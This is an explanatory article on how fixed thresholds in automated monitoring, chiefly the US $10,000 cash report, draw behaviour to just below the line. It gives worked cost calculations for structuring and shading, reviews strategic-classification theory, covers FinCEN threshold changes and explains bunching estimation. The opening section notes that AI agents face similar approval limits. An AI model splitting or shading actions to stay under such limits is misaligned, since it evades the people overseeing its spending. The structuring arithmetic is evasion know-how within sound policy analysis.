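# Staying just below the line: how fixed thresholds in automated monitoring are gamed, and what hidden, randomized and graded thresholds change

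## How a fixed monitoring threshold works: the US $10,000 cash report

A monitoring threshold is a fixed value above which a monitor acts. Speed cameras have one, and so do office expense systems that pass large claims to a manager. The best-known example in finance is the US rule that banks must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the federal government. The Treasury Department chose that figure in 1972 and has never changed it. Because the figure is public, a customer who wants to avoid a report knows to keep a deposit at $10,000 or less. This practice is common enough to have its own name, structuring, and it is a federal crime even when the money was obtained legally. The same problem can arise wherever a monitor acts on a known number, including the approval limits that companies now place on AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as making payments).

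Any monitoring threshold involves a party that sets it, a monitor that compares behaviour with it, and a monitored party. For the cash report, the Treasury sets the threshold, and its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers the reporting rules. The bank is the monitor, mostly through its software, and the customer is the monitored party. One body can hold two of these roles, as when a company both chooses a spending limit and runs the program that enforces it. In the cash case the roles are separate, and the bank's position is slightly odd because it has no say over the threshold, pays for the checking, and monitors its own customers.

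The Treasury wants to know whether a given bundle of cash comes from crime. This is hard to judge because it depends on the customer's trade, past deposits and what the customer says at the counter, and two experienced bank employees might well disagree. With the threshold, a computer only has to check whether each transaction in the country is greater than $10,000. This test is crude in both directions, since it flags a busy restaurant's weekend takings and misses a drug dealer's $8,000.

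When an amount exceeds the threshold, the monitor can file a report with an outside authority or alert someone inside the institution to review it. Banks use both for cash. Software alerts the staff to a large transaction, and the staff complete and file the report.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call a command of this kind a rule and contrast it with a standard. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, while "Do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard, because nobody knows exactly what it forbids until a court has looked at a particular drive. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the economic analysis that most later writers start from, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards.

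The timing decides who pays, and how often. A rule is expensive to make, since somebody has to study the problem and settle on a number before the first case arrives. A standard is cheap to write but expensive to use. Everyone who wants to comply has to guess what it requires, or pay a lawyer to guess, and every adjudicator has to work out the answer again. Frequency therefore drives the choice. Suppose that a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs *S* to write and *s* each time. Over *n* cases the rule is cheaper when

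*R* + *nr* < *S* + *ns*, that is, when *n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

If, hypothetically, the rule costs $10 million more to write and saves $20 on each case, it recovers that extra cost after 500,000 cases. American financial institutions filed 20.9 million large-cash reports in the 2023 fiscal year alone. Far more transactions led to no report but still had to be compared with the $10,000 threshold.

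Kaplow's second point is that people's conduct is more likely to reflect the law's content when they can easily find out what it requires of an act they are considering. This favours rules as long as they describe the conduct lawmakers care about, as a speed limit more or less does. A reporting threshold doesn't, because the Treasury has no objection to an $11,000 deposit as such and wants only to know about it. The threshold instead makes it easy for customers to learn the amount above which deposits are reported.

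Kaplow also separates a law's complexity, meaning how finely it distinguishes between kinds of behaviour, from when its detail is set, a distinction he returned to two decades later in *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012). A table with fifty conditions, all fixed in advance, is still a rule. The common complaint that rules catch the wrong people and miss the right ones is therefore often a complaint about *simple* rules, and a single dollar figure for the whole country is about as simple as a rule can be.

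Automated monitoring adds to the appeal of a fixed threshold. Once a programmer has written the comparison, checking one more transaction takes almost no extra work. Customer and bank can both predict the result. The threshold is the same for a dentist and a nightclub owner, which leaves less room for a teller's prejudices. An examiner can also audit the reports easily by running a year of cash transactions against the threshold again and listing any that are missing. It is harder to audit whether a bank should have found something *suspicious*, because that is open to argument.

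### What happens when a deposit exceeds $10,000

The large-cash report, formally a currency transaction report, is required for a deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other payment involving "more than $10,000" in currency, according to *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* in the eCFR, the federal government's online text of its regulations. A deposit of exactly $10,000 therefore requires no report. The eCFR's definitions cover only the physical transfer of currency from one person to another, so wire transfers and cheques of any size do not count. Under the eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank adds together the cash transactions that it knows were made by or for one person on the same business day. In parts of Texas and New Mexico, money services businesses such as currency exchangers and cheque cashers must temporarily report cash transactions of $1,000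 or more, under an order described in the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026).

The institution must file the report, and the customer fills in nothing. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, describes the steps. The bank first determines that a report is due, often from an automated alert. It then verifies the identity of the "conductor", the person at the counter, and collects identifying details on the conductor and on anyone the conductor is acting for. Finally, it files the report electronically.

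The form has 57 fields, some of which can hold up to 999 entries. The bank must enter names, addresses and identification numbers. Regulators also expect it to enter occupation, gender and industry code if it knows them, though these fields are not compulsory. eCFR's *§ 1010.306 Filing of reports* gives the bank 15 days to send the report to FinCEN and requires it to keep a copy for five years. FinCEN stores the reports in a database that authorized federal, state and local agencies can search, and some federal agencies download the data into their own systems.

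Nobody has to suspect wrongdoing at any point in this sequence. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that the reports largely reflect lawful activity. Banks may exempt certain customers, including government bodies, listed companies and some established cash businesses. But representatives of large and regional banks said their institutions make little use of the exemptions, because documenting one takes more time and carries more risk of a compliance failure than filing the report. This illustrates Kaplow's point about costs, since even a modest amount of judgment about which customers are harmless costs more than applying the threshold to all of them.

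FinCEN estimated in 2020 that a cash report takes about eight minutes, and GAO used FinCEN's totals to calculate an average cost of roughly $3.40 per report. Three of the bank and credit union representatives whom GAO interviewed found the estimates reasonable. Others put the cost higher, at $10 to $81, mainly because people still check what the software produces. At one bank, the branch manager's review alone can take 45 minutes. At the 2023 volume, the annual total would be about $71 million at $3.40 per report, or about $209 million at $10.

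### The suspicious activity report, and structuring

A second report, the suspicious activity report, works mostly as a standard. Congress authorized it in 1992, twenty years after the Treasury introduced the cash threshold. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1020.320 Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (2011) requires a bank to file one when a transaction involves or adds up to at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that it falls into one of several categories, such as an attempt to evade the reporting rules. The $5,000 is only a floor, and at or above it the bank must use its own judgment. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a letter answering a question about how closely institutions must watch for evasion, declined to give a formula. It said that monitoring should fit the institution's products, locations and customers,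 and could not be "one size fits all".

| | Currency transaction report | Suspicious activity report (banks) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than $10,000 in cash | At least $5,000, plus knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect |
| Kinds of payment | Physical cash only | Funds or other assets of any kind |
| Decision | A comparison | A judgment |
| Closer to | A rule | A standard |

Structuring means arranging transactions to evade a reporting requirement, usually by keeping each one below the threshold. Suppose a man sells a car for $19,800 in cash. If he deposits it all on Monday, the bank files a currency report. If he deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday, the bank files no currency report, because neither deposit exceeds $10,000 and only same-day deposits are added together. This is structuring if he divided the money to avoid the report.

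Whether cash transactions count as structuring depends on their purpose. The definition in the eCFR covers transactions "in any amount", at one institution or several, on one day or many, provided that the person acts to evade the reporting requirements. It applies wherever the money came from. If the buyer of the car had paid in two instalments and the seller had banked each one as it arrived, the bank's records would look the same, but the seller would have done nothing wrong.

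*Appendix G* of the manual that federal bank examiners use tells banks not to assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on a Monday and $9,900 on the Wednesday. They should look at the account's history and at what they know of the customer. The manual comes from the FFIEC, the council through which the US banking regulators coordinate their examinations. FinCEN and the banking regulators issued similar guidance in 2025, *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025), a transaction at or near $10,000 does not by itself oblige a bank to file a suspicious activity report.

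The system has a precise rule for large sums of cash but relies on a vague standard to deal with people who avoid that rule. Replacing judgment with a number does save work, but less than it appears from the cash report alone, because the threshold also means that someone at the bank has to judge why a customer brought in $9,900.

### How many reports, and what they are good for

Financial institutions filed more than 167 million currency transaction reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to GAO. The annual number rose from 12.9 million in 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. These reports make up about three quarters of everything that institutions file under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970.

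Inflation probably explains part of the rise. The threshold would have needed to be about $72,880 in 2023 to match the purchasing power of $10,000 in 1972, when the Treasury chose it. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. In 2023, 65 percent of reports were for $20,000 or less. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Treasury was considering a higher threshold.

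Law enforcement opens few of these reports. Over the ten years, agencies accessed about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's search portal. When GAO also counted access through the internal systems of agencies that download the data, it found that in 2023 agencies accessed less than 3 percent of the reports filed over the decade. These figures could be too high or too low, though the error would have to be very large for agencies to have accessed most of the reports. Downloading a batch of 5,000 reports counts as access even if nobody reads them, and an investigator who finds what she needs on the search results page isn't counted.

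Investigators use the reports as a searchable database, so the reports can be useful even if only a low share is ever looked up. GAO surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports, and 60 percent replied. From the replies it estimated that 96 percent of agencies had used currency reports between January 2021 and January 2024, that 91 percent considered them important to investigations or prosecutions, and that 47 percent searched them as standard practice in every case. Agencies most value the information about accounts. A report may also name the person who carried the cash for a business when the bank's own records do not, which helps investigators trace the money. An estimated 76 percent of agencies thought that raising the threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime.

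In the same survey, however, about 90 percent of agencies said they could have used suspicious activity reports if the currency reports had not existed, and 64 percent said they could have done so with similar efficiency. Hardly any agencies track what the currency reports lead to. One exception is the criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, which counted about 35 cases a year that originated from them in 2020 to 2022. That is a small number for some 20 million reports a year, but it covers only one agency and excludes cases in which a report helped an existing investigation.

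Judging by the access data, the dollar amount is a fairly weak guide to what investigators want to see, though it has the advantage that every bank can measure it in the same way. In 2023, agencies accessed 3.4 percent of reports on sums above $50,000 and 2.2 percent of those on sums below that. The type of institution made a much bigger difference. Of the reports filed in the previous five years, agencies accessed nearly 10 percent of those from money services businesses and under 3 percent of those from banks and credit unions.

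Officials at most of the law enforcement agencies GAO interviewed stressed that criminals know about the $10,000 threshold and change their behaviour because of it. Many saw this as a benefit, and it does not depend on anyone reading the currency reports. To avoid a report, a dealer with $60,000 has to make several smaller deposits or recruit helpers, and each extra visit gives bank employees another chance to notice. Institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in every fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, and agencies opened suspicious activity reports on structuring through the portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022.

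This is a good argument for the threshold, which is useful partly because the awkward steps people take to avoid it can attract suspicion. But the 900,000 cases are only suspicions, and many may involve customers like the car seller who was paid in instalments. They also include only what banks noticed, so they don't show how many people stay below the line without being suspected.

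## Why a sharp line draws behaviour to just below it, and what moving it does

A bank has to report a cash deposit of $10,001 but not one of $10,000. Economists use the term "notch" for a sudden increase in cost or burden at a threshold like this one. The notch gives people a reason to deposit slightly less, since that avoids the report entirely. Depositing much less has no further benefit, so those who respond tend to stay just below the line.

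### When splitting pays

Someone with a total of *X* in cash can avoid a report by splitting it into *n* parts, none of them above the threshold. Every part after the first costs *c* in time, travel and fees. Splitting for this purpose is also a crime, so there is an expected penalty *P*, which is the chance of prosecution multiplied by the loss that would follow. If avoiding the report is worth *R* to the person, splitting pays when

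(*n* − 1)*c* + *P* < *R*.

A man with $27,000 can deposit it all at once or in three deposits of $9,000 on different days. If each extra trip to the bank costs him $40, the two extra trips cost $80. If he also thinks splitting the deposit carries a 1 in 200 chance of a prosecution that would cost him $20,000, that adds an expected cost of $100. He will split the money if avoiding the report is worth more than $180 to him.

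Most people would pay far less than that. A restaurant owner who sees the report as a $10 nuisance will deposit the weekend's takings all at once, while someone hiding income from the tax authorities might value secrecy at several thousand dollars. But *R* measures only how much a person wants to avoid the report, not whether they are guilty. A woman with lawful savings who dislikes the government keeping records on her, or who wrongly believes that a report leads to a tax audit, could value secrecy as highly as the tax evader does.

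People also have to know about the threshold to avoid it, so banks file reports mainly on customers who don't know the rule, don't mind it, or find the extra trips too much trouble. Suppose 1,000 customers have $27,000 each and 20 of them are criminals. If nobody splits their money to stay below the threshold, 2 percent of the reports concern criminals. If 15 of the criminals and 10 of the other customers split theirs, the bank still files 975 reports, so its workload barely falls, but only 5 of those reports, or about 0.5 percent, concern criminals.

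Homeland Security officials remarked that the reports largely reflect lawful activity. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because most people who handle a lot of cash would be law-abiding even if nobody split transactions to stay below the threshold.

The splitting condition also explains why the parts are usually large. Each additional part costs *c*, so the cheapest plan uses as few as possible. A person with $95,000 needs at least ten deposits to keep each one below $10,000, and ten deposits would average $9,500. This produces an abnormal number of deposits a little below $10,000, which researchers can measure.

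### Shading a single value

Splitting changes how a person divides a total, but not the total itself. Shading means moving a single value slightly, to the favourable side of the threshold. A shopkeeper who has $10,200 to deposit and leaves $200 in the till has shaded. Shading gets harder as the value gets further from the threshold. Holding back $200 is easy, but the man with $27,000 can hardly leave $17,000 in a till. How hard splitting is depends on the number of parts.

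Shading has a well-developed mathematical theory, known as strategic classification, which studies decision rules applied to people who change their data in response. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a decision rule, and the Contestant may then change his data, which takes money or effort, before the Jury applies the rule. The Jury wants its decisions to match the Contestant's original data. The paper's introductory example is a school that uses the number of books in a household to predict how well a child will do, a method that stops working when parents buy books that nobody reads.

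In this game acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2, and a Contestant moves only if moving costs less than 2. Hardt and colleagues found a simple answer for "separable" costs. Roughly, this means that each position has a cost, and moving to a position with a higher cost costs the difference. For example, parents who go from 50 books to 100 pay for 50 books, while getting rid of books is free.

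A Contestant who moves will choose the accepted position that takes the least effort to reach. If that position is at *s* on the scale of effort, everyone who starts above *s* − 2 ends up accepted and everyone else stays rejected, however elaborate the published rule is. The Jury therefore loses nothing by replacing its rule with a plain threshold at *s*, and only has to decide where to put it. The ideal threshold is 2 units above the point at which the Jury actually wants to divide people. Hardt and colleagues proved that the Jury can find a nearly optimal threshold from a sample of past cases, by trying each candidate threshold and counting the errors that would remain after everyone had moved.

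Braverman and Garg (2020) give a numerical example in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. People have scores from 1 to 100, and those with at least 50 are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising a score costs one third per point without making anyone better qualified. If the Jury publishes a cutoff of 50, unqualified people at 48 and 49 raise their scores to 50 and get in. If it publishes 52 instead, a person at 49 stays put, because the three extra points would cost as much as acceptance is worth. People at 50 and 51 still find it worthwhile to move up, so everyone qualified gets in and nobody else does.

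This accuracy requires effort from the people at 50 and 51, two thirds and one third respectively, although their original scores already showed that they were qualified. Braverman and Garg call this wasted effort by qualified people the "cost of strategy" and subtract it from accuracy when they compare rules. Much of their paper concerns whether randomness can reduce it.

### How far a shifted line can help

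Shifting the line works only if the Jury has a fair idea of how far people will move, and it becomes harder when people differ. Suppose some people in the example can hire a tutor and pay only one sixth per point. They will move up to five points, so a cutoff of 52 lets in the unqualified people among them at 47, 48 and 49. No single cutoff is right for both groups, because raising it to 55 to keep those people out would also shut out qualified people at 50, 51 and 52 who pay the full third.

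The Jury doesn't need to know exactly what people lose by gaming the classifier. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of what spammers lose when they change a message. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when that estimate was well off and there was only a little gaming.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the assumption of separable costs strong and somewhat unrealistic, because it implies that between any two positions, moving in at least one direction has zero cost. This seems harmless for a single score, since anyone can do worse on a test without effort, but it is less plausible for rules that combine many characteristics. Hardt and colleagues showed that without the assumption, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so a fast general method almost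 certainly doesn't exist. A threshold on a single dollar amount avoids that difficulty.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to the cash report, where people want to be below the line. Suppose shopkeepers will leave up to $500 in the till to avoid a report, and the Treasury wants a report on every shop with more than $10,000 to deposit. If it set the threshold at $9,500, the shopkeeper with $10,200 would have to hold back $700, which is more than he is willing to, so the bank would file a report. But a shopkeeper with $9,800 would be in the position of the people at 50 and 51, leaving $300 in the till to avoid a report that the Treasury never wanted.

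A threshold of $9,500 does nothing about the man with $27,000, who can still make three deposits of $9,000. To stop him, the Treasury would have to lower the threshold until the extra trips cost more than secrecy is worth to him. If *T* is the threshold, he needs about *X*/*T* deposits, and splitting stops paying once

*T* < *cX* / (*R* − *P* + *c*).

Suppose a depositor has $27,000 in cash, and avoiding the report is worth $2,000 to him after he allows for the expected penalty. If each extra trip to the bank costs him $40, the threshold would have to fall to about $530 before splitting the deposit stopped being worthwhile. If he can find helpers who will make the trips for $10 each, it would have to fall to about $134. Banks would by then be reporting many ordinary cash transactions.

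In Braverman and Garg's setting, raising the cutoff can also fail when people can move between neighbouring values without effort or expense, because no cutoff then separates people who start at those values. Splitting deposits with little effort or expense comes close to this, since one more deposit lets a customer take another $10,000 under the line, however large the total is.

### Lowering the line at the border

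The United States has recently tried a much lower threshold in a few places. FinCEN can issue a geographic targeting order, which imposes extra reporting on businesses in a particular area for up to 180 days at a time. RegReport's *FinCEN order ramps up CTR filing by money services businesses* (2025) described the order of 11 March 2025, which set a $200 threshold for money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas. The order's stated aim was to combat money laundering by Mexico-based cartels. ABA Banking Journal's *Court orders pause for southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025) noted that banks in the same places kept the $10,000 threshold.

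The table applies this threshold and three others to the same $27,000, again assuming that each extra transaction costs $40 and leaving out the expected penalty. The $1,000 threshold comes from later border orders, and the $30,000 threshold from a bill in Congress.

| Reporting threshold | Fewest transactions that avoid a report | Cost of the extra transactions |
|---|---|---|
| More than $30,000 (proposed) | 1 | $0 |
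| More than $10,000 (general rule) | 3 | $80 |
| $1,000 or more (border orders since September 2025) | 28 | $1,080 |
| More than $200 (border order of March 2025) | 135 | $5,360 |

Cutting the threshold from $10,000 to $200 makes splitting 67 times as expensive. At one transaction per business day, moving the money would also take 27 weeks and give staff 135 chances to notice. The order would have been a serious obstacle for a launderer who had to use one of the covered businesses.

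But customers didn't have to use them. They could go to a business outside the 30 ZIP codes, or to a bank, and three transactions would again be enough. There is some evidence that customers did leave. Law360's *9th Circ. Rule Block Unlikely To Defer FinCEN Cartel Focus* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court found that a San Diego cheque-cashing firm and its owner were likely to suffer irreparable harm, partly because they were losing customers who were wary of the reports. According to a summary of the ruling by Zyphe, a software vendor, customers feared they would end up "on a list of criminals", and many moved to businesses in ZIP codes the order did not cover. This shows that people with small sums and little to hide found it easy to go elsewhere. A launderer would have had the same option and a stronger motive, though none of this shows that cartels moved their cash.

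The order took effect on 14 April 2025, and opponents sued the next day, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California (2025) recounted. They argued that it violated the Constitution and federal rule-making procedure, and that FinCEN lacked the statutory authority to issue it. The court temporarily blocked enforcement within days. In May a judge in Texas did the same for ten Texas businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bondi Again Blocked From Enforcing Money Transfer Reports Rule* (2025).

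In September 2025, FinCEN replaced the order with one that raised the threshold to $1,000 and added two counties in Arizona (Greenberg Traurig, *Deadline Quickly Approaching for Newly Covered MSBs*, 2025). FinCEN meant the higher threshold to reduce the "burden on legitimate businesses" (*FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*). It renewed the order in March 2026 and expanded the area covered (Money Laundering News, *FinCEN Issues Expanded Southwest Border Geographic Targeting Order*, 2026).

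In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the block on the original $200 order. The ruling protects only businesses in the San Diego area, but McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* says the court's reasoning also casts doubt on the later orders. The court held that FinCEN cannot use targeting orders to impose broad obligations on a whole category of businesses without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments. Because the court objected to the procedure, it did not decide whether $200 or $1,000 would be a sensible threshold.

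FinCEN renewed the $1,000 threshold anyway. The current version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027. It covers parts of Texas and New Mexico but no longer covers California or Arizona. Some Texas businesses remain exempt because of court orders. FinCEN's filing system still uses the general $10,000 threshold, so it may warn a business that its transaction is below that amount. The order instructs businesses to ignore this warning.

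FinCEN clearly expects people to split transactions to stay below the new threshold, because its order encourages businesses to file suspicious activity reports on transactions made to evade it. These reports are often voluntary, since the requirement to file them starts at $2,000 for some of these businesses and higher for others. A customer who divides $1,800 into two payments of $900 can therefore stay below the thresholds for both kinds of report.

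Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the renewal as a way to give law enforcement "the actionable data they need to follow the money", in a statement that the National Law Review quotes. This argument is reasonable for money services businesses, since GAO found that agencies look up reports from these businesses more than three times as often as reports from banks. A lower threshold also catches people who move small sums and never think about the rule. These benefits have to justify the extra paperwork and the loss of customers, and they shrink if the people of most interest can go to the next ZIP code.

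### Lower thresholds for electronic transfers

Splitting is even easier when nobody has to carry cash to a counter. US financial institutions must keep identifying information on transfers of $3,000 or more and pass it on with the payment. In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering this threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end outside the United States, and applying the requirements to cryptocurrency.

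Suppose someone wants to send $9,000 abroad without leaving such a record, and each extra transfer costs $1. At the old $3,000 threshold this takes four transfers, and the three extra ones cost $3. At the proposed threshold of $250, one twelfth of the old one, it would take 37 transfers, and the 36 extra ones would cost $36. That is still less than one extra trip to the bank costs the man with $27,000. A computer program could make all 37 transfers without anyone spending time on them.

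FinCEN believed criminals were increasingly using smaller transactions, according to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026), so its argument for the proposal did not depend on making it harder to split payments. If criminals were sending $500 at a time because that was all they needed, a $250 threshold would have put those payments on record, at least until the senders adapted. Coin Center, a group that promotes cryptocurrency, objected that the proposal would expose more ordinary transactions to "warrantless financial surveillance". The banks' trade association also opposed it, as ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Urges Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Lowering Reporting Threshold for Funds Transfers* (2020) reported.

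FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped the plan in November 2026. According to The Block, FinCEN's reasons were that more than five years had passed, that the cryptocurrency industry had changed, and that it wanted more public comments. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) makes clear that only the proposed change is gone. The thresholds for record-keeping and for the "travel rule", which requires information to be passed along with a payment, both stay at $3,000. Some news reports have mistakenly described the withdrawal as the end of the travel rule.

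A month earlier, FinCEN had abandoned a plan to impose new thresholds on payments to and from cryptocurrency wallets that people hold without an intermediary. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* (2026), institutions would have had to report such payments above $10,000, keep records of those above $3,000, and collect information about people who weren't their customers.

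### Raising the general threshold

Outside the border areas, there is pressure in Washington to raise the threshold. The Streamline Act, a bill in Congress, would raise the general cash threshold from $10,000 to $30,000. That would still be stricter than the original $10,000 threshold, because by GAO's inflation figures, $30,000 in 2023 bought about as much as $4,100 did in 1972.

A $30,000 threshold would have removed at least 13.6 million currency reports in 2023, since 65 percent of that year's reports were for $20,000 or less. The saving would have been modest, at about $46 million using GAO's average cost per report, and more using the costs that some bankers gave. Many customers with lawful cash would also no longer have any reason to split it. The man in the first section who sold his car for $19,800 could deposit all of it at once without a report, instead of making two deposits that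 might look suspicious.

The higher threshold would let criminals deposit up to $30,000 at once without triggering a report. Those with more would need fewer deposits, three instead of nine for $90,000, which would give bank employees fewer chances to notice a pattern. Investigators would also lose some reports they use, although in 2023 agencies looked up reports on sums below $50,000 only about two thirds as often as those on larger sums. Most agencies GAO surveyed thought a higher threshold would hurt their work.

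The strength of these objections depends on how many criminals the present line affects. Those who already easily split their money to stay below $10,000 would save only a few trips if the line rose to $30,000, and banks already have no currency reports on them. The main loss would be reports on careless or badly informed criminals, and the suspicious patterns that others leave when they try to avoid a report. The border orders lower the line, which adds reports on careless criminals but pushes careful ones towards smaller payments or other businesses.

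The Treasury may raise the thresholds. Bessent told a House panel on 15 September 2026 that the administration was moving toward relaxing transaction reporting requirements (Hill, 2026, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*). But the $10,000 threshold was still in force in mid-November, according to El Cronista's *Banks automatically report banking transactions that exceed this amount in cash*.

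Bessent's idea, according to PYMNTS, is to set higher thresholds for currency and suspicious activity reports for customers a bank has known longer, mainly to relieve small community banks. This would spare many established businesses from reports, and a bank can check the age of an account as easily as the size of a deposit. If new customers kept the lower threshold, it would also make splitting deposits harder for a criminal who opens several new accounts. But old accounts would become more valuable to anyone with cash to hide, who could pay a long-standing customer to deposit it.

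## How the pile-up below a threshold is measured, and where it has been found

An unusually large number of $9,900 deposits suggests that customers are avoiding the $10,000 threshold, though a single one proves little. Economists call this pile-up bunching and usually measure it with bunching estimation. In *Introduction to the bunching Package*, a software guide, Mavrokonstantis (2022) describes the method's aim as estimating how much of the excess in an otherwise smooth distribution comes from people's responses to a change in incentives.

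### How bunching estimation works

The method compares the number of cases just below a threshold with the number that would have been there without the threshold. Researchers can't observe the second number, so they estimate it from cases further from the threshold.

Suppose a cryptocurrency exchange checks the identity of anyone who trades $1,000 or more. A researcher with a record of every trade first counts the trades in narrow ranges of equal width, called bins, such as $900 to $920. She then sets aside the bins where she expects avoidance to have distorted the counts, here the five between $900 and $1,000. Early researchers chose these bins by eye, according to a guide on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, but there are now ways to choose them from the data.

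Next she fits a smooth curve to the counts in the remaining bins. The curve is usually a polynomial, for example

*C* = β₀ + β₁*Z* + β₂*Z*² + β₃*Z*³,

where *C* is the number of trades in a bin and *Z* is the bin's distance from the threshold. She picks the four β values that bring the curve as close as possible to the actual counts outside the window. Extending the curve across the window then gives a predicted count for each bin she set aside. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

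| Bin | Predicted trades | Actual trades | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 to $920 | 102 | 105 | 3 |
| $920 to $940 | 101 | 120 | 19 |
| $940 to $960 | 100 | 160 | 60 |
| $960 to $980 | 99 | 185 | 86 |
| $980 to $1,000 | 98 | 130 | 32 |
| Total | 500 | 700 | 200 |

The window contains 200 more trades than predicted, an excess of 40 percent. Researchers usually report the excess as a number called *b*, which compares it with the predicted count of an average bin. If *A* is the actual number of trades in the window, *E* the predicted number and *k* the number of bins, then

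*b* = (*A* − *E*) / (*E* / *k*).

Here *b* is 200 divided by 100, or 2. This means that the extra trades would fill two average bins, not that there were twice as many trades as predicted. The value depends on bin width. With ten bins of $10, the average predicted count would have been 50, and the same trades would have given a *b* of 4. Dividing *b* by the number of bins removes this dependence, because 2/5 and 4/10 both give the 40 percent excess.

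Counts fluctuate by chance, so the researcher also needs a margin of error for *b*, which she can get by bootstrapping. A computer takes the gaps between the actual and fitted counts, draws from them at random to create a slightly different set of counts, and calculates *b* again. The standard deviation of *b* across 1,000 repetitions serves as the standard error. If it were 0.5 in the example, a *b* of 2 would be four standard errors above zero, which would very rarely happen by chance.

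The standard error covers only random variation. It does not account for the possibility that trades would not have followed the curve even without a threshold. Round numbers often cause this problem, because people like to trade $500 or $1,000 and a smooth curve can't reproduce the resulting spikes. Researchers therefore repeat the calculation at placebo thresholds, which are similar numbers where no rule applies. If there were an equally large excess below $1,500, people's ordinary habits would be a better explanation than the screening rule.

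The counts above the threshold also matter, because they help distinguish shading from splitting. Shading a trade from $1,050 to $990 removes one trade from just above the threshold and adds one just below it, so if people mostly shade, the shortfall just above should be about as large as the excess below. Splitting a $2,850 trade into three of $950 removes one trade from far above the threshold and adds three below it, so if people mostly split, the shortfall will be smaller than the excess and spread over a much wider range.

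### Cryptocurrency trades just below 1,000

Banks rarely let outsiders see their customers' transactions, so bunching below the $10,000 cash threshold is hard to study. But cryptocurrency exchanges, where customers can sell Bitcoin for dollars or euros, routinely publish the size and time of every trade. In *How strong are international standards in practice?*, Nershi (2025) used these records to test how customers respond to a similar threshold.

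In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets standards against money laundering, told its members to make exchanges screen customers who trade 1,000 dollars or euros or more. To screen a customer, an exchange has to verify their identity, collect information about their income, and keep the records in case investigators want them. Some countries, including the United States and Australia, required exchanges to screen every customer. Others, such as Turkey, had not introduced any screening rule by the mid-2020 deadline. The 1,000 threshold therefore had legal consequences at only some exchanges.

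Nershi collected trades directly from the exchanges between 1 July and 3 September 2020. Websites that compile such data were less reliable because exchanges exaggerate their volumes to attract customers. One report estimated that up to 95 percent of the trades on these sites were fake. She included only sales of Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two most traded cryptocurrencies, for government-issued money. After she removed thinly traded combinations, her sample covered 22 exchanges.

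Nershi sorted the trades into bins of 10 dollars or euros between 750 and 1,250, and set aside the ten bins from 900 to 1,000. For exchanges that screen in yen, she used a threshold of 100,000 yen and scaled the bins to match. The range she set aside is fairly wide because customers may not trade right up to the threshold. An earlier draft, *How Strong Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations in Practice?* (Nershi 2020), suggested that a shrewd customer would choose something like $950, since a trade of $999 looks like avoidance.

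Her curve uses all the bins above 1,000, reasoning that customers can easily split a cryptocurrency trade of any size, so the missing trades need not come from just above the threshold. If some customers reduced trades of 1,020 or 1,050 to get below the threshold, the lower counts there would pull the curve down and could make the excess look too large. Trades at exactly 1,000, a popular round number, pull the curve up, which has the opposite effect.

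| Whom the exchange screens | Trades just below 1,000 | Trades just below the placebo thresholds of 500 and 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers trading 1,000 or more | Significant excess, except for Ethereum sold for yen | Generally no excess, except for Ethereum sold for yen |
| Every customer | No excess, and a shortfall for Ethereum | Excess below 500 for Bitcoin |
| Nobody | No excess | Excess below 500 for sales in dollars |

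These results are consistent with customers avoiding screening. A customer gains nothing by trading $990 instead of $1,010 at an exchange that screens everyone or at one that screens nobody. The shortfall for Ethereum at exchanges that screen everyone also makes sense, because customers there who would have traded slightly less than $1,000 rounded up.

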